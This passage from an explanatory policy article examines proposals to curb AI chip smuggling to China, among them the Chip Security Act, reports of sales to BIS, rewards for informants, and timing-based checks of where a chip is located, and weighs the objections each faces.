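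The Chip Security Act, one of three bills planned for inclusion in the defense bill, would have Commerce require tracking of AI chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. China denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

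Congress could still drop the three measures from the defense bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from that year's defense package. The politics are less favorable to the company this year. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%.

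### Telling BIS about every sale

Chung's team would mostly make better use of information that some agency already has or could collect. Other proposals would create records that don't exist now. One would require sellers to notify BIS whenever they export or resell AI chips, and to give the chips' serial numbers, the buyer and the address where the buyer will install them. The November 2026 rule already requires certain reports for sales to American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries, so BIS could extend a reporting system it already has to run.

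Notices would include the serial numbers and later sales that export filings leave out. They would have to cover domestic sales to help with cases like Hao Global, whose supplier was in North Carolina. If BIS had received a notice that a company with almost no assets owned thousands of H100s and H200s, it could have asked questions before anyone changed the labels.

A smuggler could lie in a notice or not send one, but the previous seller's notice would still name the smuggler as the last known owner. An inspector could then ask that owner to produce the chips with the serial numbers in that notice. Agents would no longer have to reconstruct the chain of sales from subpoenaed invoices.

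The cost to companies would be modest, because manufacturers already record serial numbers. If a year's trade involved 20,000 shipments and each notice took an hour, the industry would need the equivalent of about ten full-time workers. Compliance would be harder for small resellers than for Nvidia. BIS would also have to store the notices securely and compare them with its other records, which its present systems do badly. A database of every large AI chip purchase would be an obvious target for foreign spies, which is one reason to improve counterintelligence at Commerce.

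### Paying insiders to report

Large-scale smuggling involves many people who could report it, as someone did anonymously in Singapore's server fraud case. A reward would give more of them a reason to come forward despite the risk to their jobs.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a program to pay people who report export violations in their 2025 Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, already pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone who reported the exports behind Alpha and Omega Semiconductor's $4.25 million penalty could have received between $425,000 and about $1.3 million.

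Paying tipsters a share of the penalty collected would work badly for cases against shell companies, which may have no money left to collect. Congress could instead let BIS pay these rewards from a fund supplied by its larger penalties. Setting aside 5% of the penalties from fiscal 2025 would have provided $9.6 million. BIS would also need staff to separate real tips from mistaken ones and from those that competitors submit to cause trouble.

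Informants have an advantage over intelligence reports because they can testify. A defense lawyer would tell the jury about the informant's reward, so agents would still want documents to support the testimony. Informants also need protection, especially those in China. BIS can keep an informant's name confidential at first, but a trial may reveal it.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would test a buyer's claim about where its chips are, without a visit, by timing how long a message takes to travel. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to one of Larkfield's chips and receives a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away, because the time covers a round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least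 25 milliseconds.

A chip's reply can't arrive faster than the signal travels, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. A secret key in the chip's hardware keeps another machine from signing the reply in its place. A single late reply doesn't prove diversion, because a slow network can also cause the delay. Timing replies to several computers at known locations can narrow down where the chip is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

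Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses message times and operating data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, Voltgrid News noted.

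The requirement, as announced, would not have applied to Janford, Hao Global or Earthmade, because they were American companies and not cloud providers. It also depends on Nvidia's willingness to act against its customers. A government rule could cover resellers and require the results to go directly to BIS.

The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on its details. According to Faisal, it would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If a company could satisfy the inventory option by counting boxes, the replicas in the Super Micro case might have passed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States". Taken literally, that would exclude chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

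Tracking would probably cost little per chip where the hardware can already sign messages, but following up the results could cost much more. Suppose Commerce tracked a million chips abroad and 1% failed to respond in a given month because they were in storage, under repair or behind a firewall. Officials would have to ask about 10,000 chips, the number in 1,250 typical servers. They could start with owners with suspicious payments or many unresponsive chips.

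The table below compares what each measure might have revealed in the main cases, assuming the prosecutors' allegations are true where nobody has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Notices of sales | Rewards for insiders | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | A real estate company owned AI chips | Perhaps a supplier's employee | Less certain, because A100s may be too old for secure replies |
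| Hao Global | A company with almost no assets bought thousands of chips | Workers who changed the labels | Chips silent or too far from their declared site |
| Earthmade | The declared owners, some of them false | Staff of the Malaysian shipping companies | Servers missing from the declared sites |
| Super Micro's customer | Monthly purchases rose from about $8 million to over $130 million | People who prepared the August audit | Replicas couldn't answer |
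| Megaspeed | How many chips it had and where | Data center staff | Whether the 50,000 missing chips were running, and roughly where |

None of these measures would reveal remote use, because a server in Malaysia would pass its location check whether its user was a local hospital or a laboratory in Beijing.

### Company secrets and commercial spying

Companies may share less with BIS if they think intelligence agencies will see their data. A server maker that reports a suspicious customer may also reveal prices, product plans and details about innocent customers. Foreign companies might avoid American chips if buying them meant appearing in an intelligence database.

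To address this objection, Chung proposes keeping companies' compliance reports away from the people who decide what the intelligence agencies collect. Separate BIS staff would deal with industry, and inspectors general or other independent reviewers would check for misuse. The agencies would concentrate on smugglers abroad instead of American companies' business.

Complete separation would defeat part of the plan's purpose, though. If Larkfield's supplier tells BIS about the strange payment from Hong Kong, the intelligence officers need the trading company's name to investigate it. BIS could share the names of the foreign parties, keep a record of each name it shared, and withhold the supplier's prices and designs. An inspector general's audit could then show companies whether BIS had kept to the arrangement.

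A second objection concerns the long-standing US ban on intelligence agencies stealing foreign companies' secrets to help American ones. Chung says uncertainty about this rule makes agencies reluctant to work on export enforcement. But a 2014 presidential directive stated that identifying violations of trade rules or sanctions does not count as seeking a competitive advantage, so finding out who really owns Larkfield seems to be a proper task.

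Information the agencies collect incidentally poses more risk. An intercept about a smuggled server could also contain a Chinese chipmaker's prices or designs, and part of Commerce's job is to help American companies sell abroad. The agencies could remove such details before sending a report to BIS and allow only enforcement staff to read it. Clearer written guidance, which Chung requests, would help analysts decide what to remove.

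### When secret intelligence is wrong

Intelligence can be wrong, and a company that BIS lists by mistake has little recourse. Putting intelligence officers inside BIS could lead to more mistakes if their colleagues assume that a secret report is more reliable than an ordinary one.

But closer contact also makes errors easier to find. A BIS analyst who gets two reports by email may not know that both came from the same broker in Shenzhen. An officer from the agency that wrote them can check and tell the analyst to count them as one, without naming the broker. Section 603 of S. 4615 would write the intelligence community's existing standards for analysis into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. These standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain how certain they are. BIS would benefit from insisting on that information even in one-paragraph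 tips.

The best protection against wrong intelligence is to use it first for steps that do little harm if it is wrong, such as inspecting a site or questioning the seller. If an officer visited Larkfield's site on a false tip that it was empty and found the servers running, the company would lose only an afternoon.

### When officials know and still do not act

More intelligence changes little if the government already knows about a buyer or a gap in the rules and chooses not to act. Officials suspected Megaspeed about two years before BIS listed it. The government also suspended the affiliates rule during trade talks with China, even though BIS had warned about the gap the rule closed.

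Chung answers that better intelligence makes restrictions easier to accept, because BIS can aim them at companies with proven ties to China's military or security services and leave other customers alone. This should help when officials object that a broad rule would hurt American exporters, but it won't help much when they object to punishing any Chinese company during a negotiation, however strong the evidence.

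Section 709 would also send its assessments outside Commerce, to the congressional intelligence committees, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licenses. Together they would give lawmakers the information and power to challenge a licensing decision, but the assessments would arrive too early or too late to matter unless Congress coordinated the two timetables. Section 807 would prohibit payments to obtain national security licenses, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report. That could affect the government's share of H200 revenue.

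A written warning also makes inaction easier to investigate later. If a team at BIS had sent its superiors a dated report on Megaspeed in 2024, senators could now ask who read it and why the company could still buy chips. An official who expected that question might act sooner, but the law would still leave the decision to the administration.
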